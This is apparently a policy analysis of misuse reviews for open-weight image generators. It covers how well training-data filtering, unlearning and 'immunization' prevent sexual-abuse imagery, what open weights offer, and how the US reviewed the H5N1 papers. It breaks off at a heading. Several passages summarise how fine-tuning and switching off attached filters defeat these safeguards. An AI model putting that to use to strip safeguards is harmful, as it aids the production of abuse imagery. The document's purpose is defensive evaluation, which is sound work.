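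A reviewer can more credibly compare how easy two models are to abuse than predict how many people will abuse them. Abusers preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the filtered version 2.0, which suggests that ease of misuse affects what they choose. But their choice also depends on how realistic the pictures are, what hardware the model needs and which adapters other people have shared. Most of those adapters appear after the review. The certificate should carry a date and list the attacks tried, because a cheaper way of retraining can quickly make it obsolete.

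## Whether safeguards survive after release

A reviewer who finds a model too easy to abuse can ask the developer for stronger safeguards. With open weights, those safeguards have to keep working on computers the developer does not control. Filters that run alongside the model offer almost no protection in that setting. Removing sexual pictures from the training data has worked best, although fine-tuning can undo it. Methods for removing what a finished model has learned have mostly failed once researchers retrained the model.

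### Filters attached to the model

Anyone who runs a model at home can switch off a filter attached to it, as with Stable Diffusion 1.0. Casper and colleagues call this trivial. It requires no retraining and does not reduce picture quality.

Filters are still worth including with a published model. Companies that build lawful products on the model can use them to catch abusive requests from customers, and they spare ordinary users explicit pictures they did not ask for. But a reviewer should disregard them when judging what a determined user could do.

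### Filtering sexual pictures out of the training data

Data filtering happens before training. A classifier scores each picture for how likely it is to be sexual, and the developer removes those above a chosen threshold. The model then learns little about nude bodies, so it has no suppressed ability that a user could restore. Someone who wants explicit pictures has to train it further first, which takes suitable pictures, hardware and some skill.

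The best real-world evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, three months after version 1.0. The company trained it on part of LAION-5B, after using LAION's own scores to remove adult content. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for explicit images made with three generations of Stable Diffusion, and for explicit models that users had derived from each:

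| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content in training data | barely filtered | filtered | not disclosed |
| Search hits for explicit images | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 300,000 |
| Explicit derivative models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Version 1.x had about 1,400 times as many image hits as version 2.x, and 199 times as many explicit models. These gaps exaggerate what the filter did, because few people used version 2.x for anything. Dividing the explicit models by the ratio in the last row gives roughly 75,700 ordinary models for version 1.x and 930 for version 2.x, an 81-fold difference. The gap in explicit models therefore has two parts:

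199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

The 81 reflects how much more popular version 1.x was in general. The 2.45, which is 0.49 divided by 0.20, is the fairer figure because it compares how often people who built on each version made something explicit. About a third of the models derived from version 1.x were explicit, compared with a sixth for version 2.x, so the effect is still substantial.

It could also be too low. If people abandoned version 2.x because it could not make explicit pictures, the filter caused part of the 81-fold difference as well. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues gave that reason. Another complained that the model was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which would have put off people with no interest in nudity. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that version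 2.x also used a different text encoder and a higher resolution. Nobody can now separate these causes, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in design and users' preferences may have contributed.

SDXL is weak evidence about filtering. Explicit models became more common again with SDXL, which seems to complete the pattern, and Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI went back to training on sexual pictures after the complaints. But the company's technical report gives no details about such content. The complaints show why a developer may hesitate to filter when others don't. Users who disliked version 2.x could return to version 1.5, and a rule that applied to every developer would at least stop new competitors from attracting them with unfiltered models.

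Filtering also varies in quality. Later researchers got sexually explicit pictures out of version 2.x despite its filter, and Wan 2.1 became popular for sexual videos even though Alibaba had used filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole fields of science from a language model's training text can durably keep that knowledge out of the model, but removing examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, has no lasting effect. Nudity may be closer to toxic language, because a model that draws clothed people well already has most of the ability it needs to draw nude ones.

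### Keeping children apart from adult sexual material

A developer can follow Thorn's advice to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content by removing either kind from the training data. Creţu and colleagues tested removing the pictures of children. They used images of a child wearing glasses as a legal substitute for CSAM and measured whether a model could produce them.

Pictures of children were difficult to detect automatically. The best of more than 20 methods detected 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that did not. In a dataset of billions of pictures, it would miss millions that contained children. It was also slow, taking nine days on eight graphics processors to check 34 million pictures.

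The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty by *Q*, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, then *Q* is the smallest whole number for which

1 − (1 − r)^Q ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts, so more than a fifth of attempts succeeded. After brief fine-tuning, they needed at most one more attempt than an unfiltered model.

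Better detection would not have solved the problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by choosing a cartoon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The researchers concluded that filtering out children gives "no protection to open-weight models".

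That conclusion is well supported for anyone able to fine-tune a model, but the experiment has limits. Abuse images are more complex than pictures of a clothed child in glasses, and the test models were much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective on larger training sets, because more pictures of children would get past the filter.

They also did not test removing adult sexual content from the training data while keeping images of children. They chose to remove images of children partly because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define for a filter. For a general image model, however, removing sexual content looks like the better choice, because it works against NCII as well as CSAM and does less damage to everyday pictures. One test model trained without images of children was worse at drawing playgrounds and drew older-looking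 women when asked for a mother.

### Unlearning

Unlearning modifies a finished model. In one common form, the developer trains the model a little further so that it responds to a word such as "nudity" as it would to a blank prompt. This costs far less than building a new model and can work well against people who only type prompts, but it often leaves what the model learned about the concept in place.

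Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, explain the weakness with a result from information theory. Let *x* be an unwanted picture, *z* the activity in the model's internal layers and *y* its output, and let *I* measure how much one reveals about another. Because the model computes its output from its internal layers, the output cannot contain more information about the picture than those layers do:

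I(x; z) ≥ I(x; y)

Unlearning can nearly eliminate a concept from an image model's output while leaving much of the model's knowledge of that concept intact. Fine-tuning then only has to reconnect that knowledge to the output.

A harmless experiment shows how quickly this can happen. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) covers six unlearning methods that researchers used to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to restore the style with a LoRA adapter and recorded how often the model still failed to produce it:

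| Unlearning method | Style absent before retraining | Style absent after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| Four others | – | 1.5% to 18.5% |

A reviewer who tested the unlearned models only before the attack would have preferred CeFlune to AdvUnlearn, but CeFlune's protection was gone after 100 steps. AdvUnlearn did much better, but 100 steps is a short attack, and a painter's style may be easier or harder to restore than nudity.

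Suppressed abilities can also return by accident. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated subjects can weaken or even reverse unlearning. They traced this partly to attention heads, components that help determine which parts of its input a model combines. Some heads change little during fine-tuning. When unlearning has altered these heads, later fine-tuning tends to bring their output back towards the original model's.

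Their remedy leaves the stable heads alone and makes the changes elsewhere in the network. They report that suppressed concepts then return less easily. That would help a hobbyist who wants to add a new art style and doesn't want to restore nudity. But the method is meant to survive fine-tuning on other subjects, so its success there is little evidence that it would stop someone who deliberately tries to restore a particular concept.

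### Unlearning built to resist retraining

Some researchers try to make the unwanted ability hard to relearn, an approach they call immunization. Abdalla and colleagues' method, GIFT, alternates between two kinds of training. One preserves the model's skill at harmless pictures. The other adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E + βN

Here *E* is the model's prediction error on unwanted pictures, *N* is the distance between its internal activity on those pictures and random noise, and *β* sets the balance between them. Lowering *L* makes the model worse at producing the unwanted pictures and also scrambles the information about them in its internal layers, which ordinary unlearning tends to leave intact.

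Abdalla and colleagues applied GIFT to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then retrained the model on explicit pictures. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, requests for explicit content still produced noise or failed images, while the model could learn harmless subjects. A model with ordinary unlearning quickly regained the ability to produce explicit content.

This is the most encouraging result for image models, but it comes from a small test. The researchers used 20 explicit pictures to build the defence and another 20 to attack it. Real abusers can collect far more. The test also stopped at 2,500 steps, so it doesn't show when the protection would fail. In a separate test, GIFT completely blocked Van Gogh's style for only about 600 steps. After that the model began to copy its training pictures, though it still could not apply the style to a new subject. Abdalla and colleagues protected against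 one concept at a time, and they say the method does not guarantee full immunity.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four other immunization methods and found that protection weakened greatly, or disappeared, when the retraining differed from what the defender had expected. For one method, the average protection score fell from about 21 to −5. A negative score means the immunized model learned the blocked styles better than the original did. Preparing the defence for some of these differences in advance did not restore the protection.

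Li, Wang and colleagues tested image generators using painters' styles and did not test GIFT. GIFT's 2,500-step result therefore remains unrefuted, but it has the same weakness as the results they overturned, because the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. A reviewer could reasonably ask a developer to use such a method as an extra safeguard, but should have a separate team try to break it before giving it much weight.

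### Why data checks belong before training

Developers cannot reliably remove what a model has learned, so a reviewer cannot wait until the model is finished and then ask for corrections. Mistakes in the training data are very hard to repair, and LAION-5B is the clearest example.

The dataset consists of more than five billion links to pictures on the web. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that more than 1,000 of them led to verified abuse images, according to Tech Policy Press. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, LAION said it had built its own "rigorous filters" and used them to remove illegal content before releasing its datasets. According to Creţu and colleagues, LAION had looked for suspicious keywords and for hashes of known abuse images.

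A thousand links in five billion is one in five million, so a reviewer who looked at 10,000 random pictures would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore almost useless, and a proper check has to compare every picture with lists of known abuse images. Developers also need to check the pictures they download, because the picture behind a link can change after someone has checked it.

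Even a small number of such pictures can do harm. The Stanford researchers quoted by 404 Media thought the material probably influenced what models could produce. They were also concerned that repeated copies of the same picture reinforce the images of particular victims.

*LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024) mentions LAION's safety review of the dataset. That review could improve later models, but it could not change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

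Another reason to check early is that mistakes can be hard to correct later. Casper and colleagues warn that a filtering mistake may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when the developer may have to start again. Filtering itself can take much less computing power than training. It took less than 1% as much in a language-model project they cite, although it also removed many harmless documents.

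If a misuse review begins only after the model is finished, the most useful safeguard, filtering the training data, is too expensive to require. A reviewer could instead examine the developer's plan for collecting and filtering data before training starts, then test the finished model to see whether the plan worked. Small developers who build on someone else's base model could not filter its training data themselves, and would need evidence from the original developer.

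### How strong a safeguard has to be

Creţu and colleagues offer a demanding definition of security. Let *t₁* be the time someone needs to modify a model and *t₂* the time needed to make and check one picture, with *Q* again the number of attempts. The model is secure against a particular method of attack if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where *t_max* is long enough to make the attack pointless, such as 20 years. A hosted service can try to make *Q* very large. For open weights, Creţu and colleagues say developers should aim to make *t₁* comparable to the time needed to train a model from scratch. No safeguard for image models comes close, since the modifications in their own tests took less than an hour.

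Casper and colleagues set the more realistic goal of making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. How much effort is enough depends on the abuser. Teenagers acting on impulse may give up quickly, but people who seek CSAM are often far more persistent. Creţu and colleagues point out that these offenders already break the law, may pool their resources and may regard days of computing as safer than obtaining real abuse images. Some already fine-tune models on abuse images, according to Thorn's case study for the Partnership on AI (2024).

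Sharing reduces the effort per user further. If one skilled person spends 100 hours stripping a safeguard and 10,000 people download the result, the work averages 36 seconds per user. If hosting sites remove the stripped version quickly and only ten people find it, the average is ten hours. The same safeguard can therefore be nearly worthless or a serious obstacle to casual abusers, depending on what hosting sites do after release.

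A more useful requirement than complete prevention is that an unskilled person with an ordinary home computer should not be able to get realistic abusive pictures from the published weights within a few days, even with all attached filters switched off. Testers could check this for adult nudity with existing fine-tuning tests. A developer who had carefully filtered the training data might well pass, but relying on an attached filter would lead to failure within minutes.

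## What openness gives, and what a review would cost

Holding developers to such a standard takes time and money, and it could keep useful weights from people who would never abuse them. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into outside oversight, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. A cheap hosted service could provide some of these without releasing the weights, so only the benefits that require access to the weights count against a review. Researchers have measured a few of those well, particularly in medicine and deepfake detection. The claims about privacy and artistic control rest mostly on assertion and single examples.

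### Research on safeguards and detection

Most experiments on unlearning and immunization use downloadable versions of Stable Diffusion, because researchers need the weights to alter a model and then attack it. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a benchmark that compares unlearning methods on nudity and violence, still leaves Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL for future work. Research that relies on models this old would lose little if a new model came out two months late.

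Detectors of fake pictures work better when they are trained on pictures from many different models. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, downloaded 4,763 image models from Hugging Face and generated about 400 pictures with each. They trained detectors on pictures from between 3 and 3,333 models, keeping the total number of pictures at 100,000. Performance rose steadily with the number of models, even on types of generator missing from the training data, and began to level off at about 1,000 models. Their best detector, trained on the whole collection, was right 89% of the time on pictures from 21 generators that were not in its training data. Park and Owens still advise against using such detectors directly on real cases, where a mistake could mean falsely accusing someone of faking a picture.

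Newer results offer less support for openness, because newer generators seem to be harder to detect whether or not they are open. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that the best detector scored 99.7% on the open Stable Diffusion 1.4, while none scored above 76.4% on OpenAI's closed GPT-Image-2. Two other models show the opposite pattern, with a best score of 98.5% on the closed Midjourney v5 and only 89.1% on Stable Diffusion 3, which is from an open family.

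Published weights also let other laboratories repeat an experiment exactly. *DF26* (2026), a test set of deepfake videos, includes open models partly because their saved versions and settings are reproducible. Generating its 1,626 open-model videos took about 440 hours of processor time.

Watermarking research is useful, but it is a more doubtful benefit of openness because it mostly addresses a problem that publishing the weights creates. A hosted service can mark every picture before sending it, but someone running a model at home can skip that step, so the developer has to train the mark into the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a method that does this, mainly for text models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method detected 70% of marked outputs after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best rival methods.

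### Medical and scientific images

The strongest measured benefit comes from chest X-rays. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 68,000 X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and patients' age, sex and race, which took about 14 hours of processor time. They used the resulting model to make 565,154 artificial X-rays, including far more from groups that were scarce in the real data.

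They then trained disease classifiers on the artificial X-rays first and the real ones afterward. These classifiers scored 6.5% higher on average than those trained only on real X-rays, and the gap between patient groups in how often disease was missed shrank by 19.3%. Training on a mix of real and artificial X-rays raised scores by only 2.7%. The result is fairly solid because the tests covered more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions, but they measured how well the classifiers performed, not whether patients' health improved.

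Some research depends on fine-tuning an image model, which isn't possible with a hosted model that only takes prompts. In *Aiding Medical Diagnosis through Image Synthesis and Classification* (2025), unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 0.122 out of 1 at producing recognisable pictures of diseased tissue, and many of its pictures made no anatomical sense. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter and automatically checking the output made the pictures realistic. *Synthetic plant disease image generation to improve segmentation tasks in low-resource settings* describes a similar use of adapters to make pictures of diseased leaves. A company could offer fine-tuning on its own servers, but a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' scans there.

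The X-ray project is also a good test of what researchers would lose if models were reviewed. It used Stable Diffusion 2.1, from a generation of models whose training data Stability AI had filtered to remove sexual pictures. An earlier version used the barely filtered Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the team switched because 2.1 was a better base. The filter did not stop them, and a delay of a few months would not have either, since 2.1 was more than two years old when they published. A project on skin disease might need pictures of unclothed bodies, but its researchers could add clinical photographs through fine-tuning.

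### Private use and artists' own styles

People who run a model on their own devices can keep sensitive pictures off outside companies' servers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Many hobbyists can afford the hardware. According to an *image generation guide* on the University of Virginia's website, the smallest FLUX.2 [klein] model needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, or 6 when compressed.

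It is much less clear how many people want this. In Artificial Analysis' *State of Generative Media Survey Report 2025* (2025), the 139 personal users of image models who answered the question overwhelmingly used ready-made apps, and relatively few ran models themselves. ComfyUI, whose software lets artists chain models together, reports 4 million users and more than 150,000 downloads a day. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many people work privately, because the software also runs in the cloud. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a forum for people who run language models at home, found little earlier research on why users choose open models at all.

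The privacy of running a model locally also protects abusers. *Protosampling* (2026) presents a drawing tool whose designers chose local models for finer control and also mention privacy. They acknowledge that nothing stops people from making malicious pictures locally.

Artists can use the weights to train a model on their own work. In *BLK-Assist*, Grimes and Harrison (2026) trained a LoRA adapter of FLUX.1 [dev] for the artist Adam Dryden, using 75 of Dryden's pictures and 25 close-up details. The adapter produces sketches in Dryden's style, and the team has kept it private. Grimes and Harrison suggest that such tools could help artists with disabilities keep working. They did not test this or the artist's satisfaction, and they acknowledge that their study of one artist lacks a broad quantitative evaluation.

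People customise image models on a huge scale. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters on Civitai in January 2025. About half of the models on the site were tagged "character" and a third "anime", while around 15% of the adapters copied particular people. The share of posted images that Civitai rated above its all-ages level rose from 41% to 80% in two years. Many of these images are presumably lawful pictures of invented adults. Filtering would reduce the benefits of open models if such pictures count as a benefit; otherwise, those benefits are far smaller than the download figures suggest.

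Filtering is less of a threat to artists who want a model to reproduce their own style. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX hardly respond to artists' names, possibly because the developers filtered their training data. Dryden's adapter still worked on a FLUX model because the artist supplied the pictures.

### Competition and prices

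Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by asking people to choose between pairs of pictures. These were some of its ratings and prices in September 2026:

| Model | Weights | Rating | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | closed | 1195 | $210.70 |
| Meta Muse Image | closed | 1112 | $10 |
| Alibaba Qwen-Image-2.1 | open | 1035 | not sold |
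| FLUX.2 [pro] | closed | 1002 | $30 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | open | 1000 | $12 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] Turbo, from fal | open | 998 | $8 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] Flash, from fal | open | 984 | $5 |

The fal versions show how open weights can lower prices. Within about a month of FLUX.2 [dev]'s release, fal retrained it into a faster model that costs a third less and has almost the same rating. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with GPT Image 2.5. But Meta's closed model is cheaper than FLUX.2 [dev] and people clearly prefer its pictures, so low prices don't depend on open weights. Competition from open models may have pushed Meta's price down, but it's impossible to tell from prices alone.

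Open models also do worse on paid work. *ServImage* (2026) tested 16 models on real commercial jobs together worth $295,000. Google's best closed model did well enough to earn 82.7% of that, while the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image, did well enough to earn 25.6%. In *The State of Generative Media 2026*, Li and Moore (2026) say businesses choose open models because they can customise them, not because of the price. They work for a venture capital firm and give no figures, but their claim fits the evidence from artists and hospitals.

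There is no good estimate of what open image models are worth to the economy. *Beyond the Binary* notes that studies of open-weight models' economic impact are limited and cites evidence from related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses competition mathematically, but it assumes that openness makes a model cheaper to adapt without measuring by how much.

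### Which benefits would survive a review

A review could lead to filtered training data, a delay, or gated access, in which only approved people get the weights. The evidence suggests these effects:

| Benefit | Filtered | Two months late | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard research | mostly survives | survives | survives for approved laboratories |
| Deepfake detection | survives | survives | badly weakened |
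| Medical and scientific images | mostly survives | survives | mostly survives |
| Private local use | survives, except for nudity | survives | lost for most people |
| Artists' own styles | survives, except for nudity | survives | lost for most people |
| Competition and prices | mostly survives | slightly weakened | mostly lost |

Gating access to models does the most damage. Park and Owens could not have applied separately for access to 4,763 models, and most of those models would not exist if hobbyists had been unable to download the originals. A delay could even help detection if the developer used the time to give sample images to people who build detectors.

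Filtering makes some safeguard research harder, because researchers can test methods for unlearning nudity only on a model that can draw it. They can still use the unfiltered models already in circulation, though.

### Delay, fees and small teams

No public record shows how long an independent review of an image model would take. The nearest case is FLUX.2, whose [dev] and [klein] models Cinder tested before release, but Black Forest Labs doesn't say how long the tests took or what Cinder charged. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* page, the company released [dev] on 25 November 2025 and the [klein] models on 15 January 2026, so a developer can use outside testers and still make two releases in 51 days. Cinder tested unfinished versions while training continued, which probably saved time. A board that started only when the model was complete would be slower. The US biology policy of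 July 2026 provides for a 90-day review.

Li and Moore write that new video models arrived every four to six weeks in 2025, so a developer delayed 90 days by a review could find two or three rival models already out. The public would lose less than the developer, since people could use those models in the meantime. But they might stay with a model that has weaker safeguards, so a review that delayed only careful developers could increase abuse. In September 2026 the highest-rated open model was Alibaba's, and in Black Forest Labs' comparison, Alibaba's earlier models had far more vulnerabilities than FLUX.2.

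Labour would be a large part of the fee. If a person needs two minutes to grade each output, running one version of one model through Cinder's 3,800 prompts once means about 127 hours of grading, or three working weeks. Black Forest Labs can afford that, but Moroianu and colleagues trained their X-ray model in 14 hours of processor time, so the review would have taken longer than the training.

A rule that covered every modified model would be unworkable, since grading Civitai's 221,304 adapters this way would take 28 million hours. Fixed costs hurt small developers most, and this group is growing. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads across all kinds of models rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which analysed 851,000 models on the site, describes a growing layer of developers who adapt base models for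 efficiency or artistic expression. A sensible rule would apply to capable new base models and let a university build on a reviewed one without a second review.

### Leaks, refusals and releases that never happen

Reviewers who test fine-tuning need to work with the weights, and each extra copy is another chance for a leak, though nobody has measured how likely a leak is. A leaked model would reach the public without any of the changes the review was meant to produce. Testing on the developer's own machines would reduce this risk but make the reviewers somewhat less independent.

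Reviewers may also refuse too often, because newspapers will name them if they approve a model that people use to abuse children, while a hospital may never find out that they refused a model that would have helped it. The FLUX.2 tests ended in five releases out of five, but this is no evidence against that bias, because the company itself decided whether to release.

Some developers might decide that publishing is no longer worth the trouble. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a scale from 0 to 1 and works out how rules change the point a developer chooses. The analysis is theoretical, and there are no data on how many image models a review would deter. Developers already hold models back for commercial reasons, as Black Forest Labs does by selling FLUX.2 [pro] only as a service, so a small extra burden could be enough to stop them from publishing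 the next one. The public would then lose that model's benefits but also avoid whatever abuse it would have added.

### A simple test

These costs fit into a version of the earlier inequality that counts delay separately. A review pays when

q × s × H > c + t × B

Here *q* is the chance that the review changes the release, *H* is now the total harm people are expected to do with the unreviewed model, and *s* is the share of that harm that a changed release avoids after some abusers have switched to other tools. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the review, *t* is the delay in months, and *B* is the benefit lost per month of delay.

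With invented units, let *H* = 100, *q* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *B* = 4:

| *s* | Delay | Harm avoided | Cost | Does the review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 months | 10 | 9 | yes, barely |
| 0.1 | 2 months | 5 | 9 | no |
| 0.2 | 3 months | 10 | 13 | no |
| 0.1 | 2 weeks | 5 | 3 | yes |

The longest delay worth accepting is (q × s × H − c) / B, which is two and a quarter months when *s* is 0.2 and one month when *s* is 0.1. Nobody knows *s* for any image model, but a government can control *t* by setting a deadline and starting the review during training.

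*B*, like marginal risk, should count only what the new model adds to existing ones. For another generator of ordinary quality, *B* may be close to zero, in which case even a slow review would sacrifice little. But *H* × *s* may also be close to zero, in which case the review would achieve little.

The formula assumes that every model is eventually released. Suppose a model would be useful for 24 months and reviewers wrongly refuse one harmless model in 20. Each wrong refusal loses 96 units, which adds 4.8 to the average loss per review. Review would then fail in the case in the table's first row, with a benefit of 10 against a loss of 13.8. Limiting refusals to clearly defined failures could therefore matter as much as finishing reviews quickly.

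### Who bears the harm

Most of the people who benefit from a release are not the people it harms, so weighing the benefits against the harms requires someone to decide how many cheaper pictures equal one abused child, which no experiment can determine. If each unit of harm counts as 1.8 units of benefit, the second row of the table changes from a clear failure to a tie.

The benefits are also easier to count than the harms. Developers can cite downloads and prices, but abusive pictures made at home mostly stay hidden, so even an honest estimate using the formula will tend to understate *H*.

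Kerry Smith of the Internet Watch Foundation rejects any such trade-off. People who agree could still use the formula in a limited way. They would first set a minimum safety standard for every published model, then compare costs and benefits only among the ways of meeting it. The choice between a two-week test and a three-month one would then depend on cost.

Open weights offer more than convenience, since research that uses them could improve X-ray classifiers and spare patients a missed diagnosis. But people who refuse to trade a child's safety for cheaper pictures can support filtering and a short delay without giving up that research. They would face a much harder choice over gated access, which would also take the weights away from artists like Dryden.

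## What happened when life-science papers were reviewed before publication

Biology journals have faced a similar choice for more than twenty years. A paper on how a pathogen could become more dangerous may help people prepare for an epidemic, but it may also help someone who wants to start one, and nobody can recall it after publication. Journals and a US government board have therefore reviewed some papers for possible misuse before publication. They have sometimes delayed or edited a paper but have hardly ever kept one from the public. In the best-known case, the board asked the journals to withhold the methods from two papers on bird flu, then changed its mind four months later.

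### Where the American board came from

In early 2001 Australian scientists reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed even immunised mice, and other researchers worried that someone could make smallpox deadlier in a similar way. That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to several American public figures. The US government responded by spending billions of dollars on research into dangerous pathogens. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, scientists feared heavy-handed regulation and were anxious to show they could police their own work.

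Journal editors acted first, in early 2003, when an informal group of 32, most of them based in the United States, agreed on voluntary guidelines. Editors could modify or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit to society (Rappert 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). But the editors also held that a paper must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work (*Dual dual-use research of concern*), and those details are usually what a security reviewer would most like to remove.

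A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, then proposed a wider system. Its 2004 report, usually called the Fink report, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve a security review before they begin. These are experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
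- help a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape detection
- make it possible to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon

The committee wanted existing laboratory-safety committees to carry out these reviews and a national board to advise on policy. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in 2004, and its first 23 members took their oath in June 2005. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a board with 25 voting members, whose expertise ranges from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing, and non-voting members from 15 federal agencies.

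NSABB could give advice, but it had no legal authority to stop a paper or require changes (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Under a 1985 presidential directive, scientists could publish fundamental research freely unless the government classified it, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* notes that the policy offered nothing in between except export controls. Removing a few dangerous details from a paper therefore usually required the authors and editors to agree.

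In 2007 the board defined "dual-use research of concern" as research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. It recommended that scientists look for such risks from the start of a project. The government had not put this into practice when the bird-flu papers arrived four years later.

### The two bird-flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 59% of the people known to have caught it, though this figure may be too high because it leaves out people who never saw a doctor. It rarely spread between people. In 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, called for experiments on how that might change. NIH then funded work by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between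 ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. The experiments fell into at least two of Fink's seven categories, but one member of the 2006 panel recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface" in its discussions.

In 2011 Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on NSABB, writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. On 12 October, eight members received copies with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined in, and the members held more than 24 hours of conference calls over five and a half weeks. On 21 November NSABB recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments.

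The members explained their unanimous decision in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They considered the potential harm to the public to be "of unusually high magnitude" and thought the details could help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus. Health officials could still benefit from the main finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the board also feared that full publication would lead more laboratories to work with the viruses, making an accident more likely. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of cutting a scientific paper but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat.

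Both journals agreed in principle to remove the details if the government found a way to give them to researchers and health officials who needed them. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan". The government said it was working on one. Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused such experiments in January 2012 while the discussion continued.

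The government never built the channel for sharing this information with approved applicants. Running it would have meant deciding who could see the details, checking applicants in many countries, and keeping the information confidential once hundreds of people had it. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* says no authority was both able and willing to do this, partly because one laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international.

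In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to look for a practical solution. They read the papers with and without the disputed details and agreed that removing the details was not viable, because health officials urgently needed the findings. Some also doubted that removal would work, since the methods were not new and knowledgeable scientists could guess what was missing. The group preferred to publish the papers in full, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review laboratory safety.

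Most of the participants were flu researchers, and Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their own work. The organisers had also asked the group to find a practical solution and leave the wider debate for later. The meeting is therefore better evidence that a secure channel was hard to build than that the papers were safe.

The US government asked NSABB to reconsider, and the board met on 29 and 30 March. Members spent two hours reading revised manuscripts, then questioned the authors. They voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The health department accepted both recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

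Before the board's second review of Fouchier's paper, the Dutch government also invoked European export-control law, which can require a licence before sensitive technical information leaves a country. Francis Collins (2012), the NIH director, acknowledged in a statement on the board's review that the work was subject to Dutch law and that the Dutch government was conducting its own review. Although the United States had funded the research and an American journal had accepted the paper, the Dutch authorities had a legal power over the manuscript that NSABB lacked. They did not ultimately prevent its publication.

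### Why the board changed its mind

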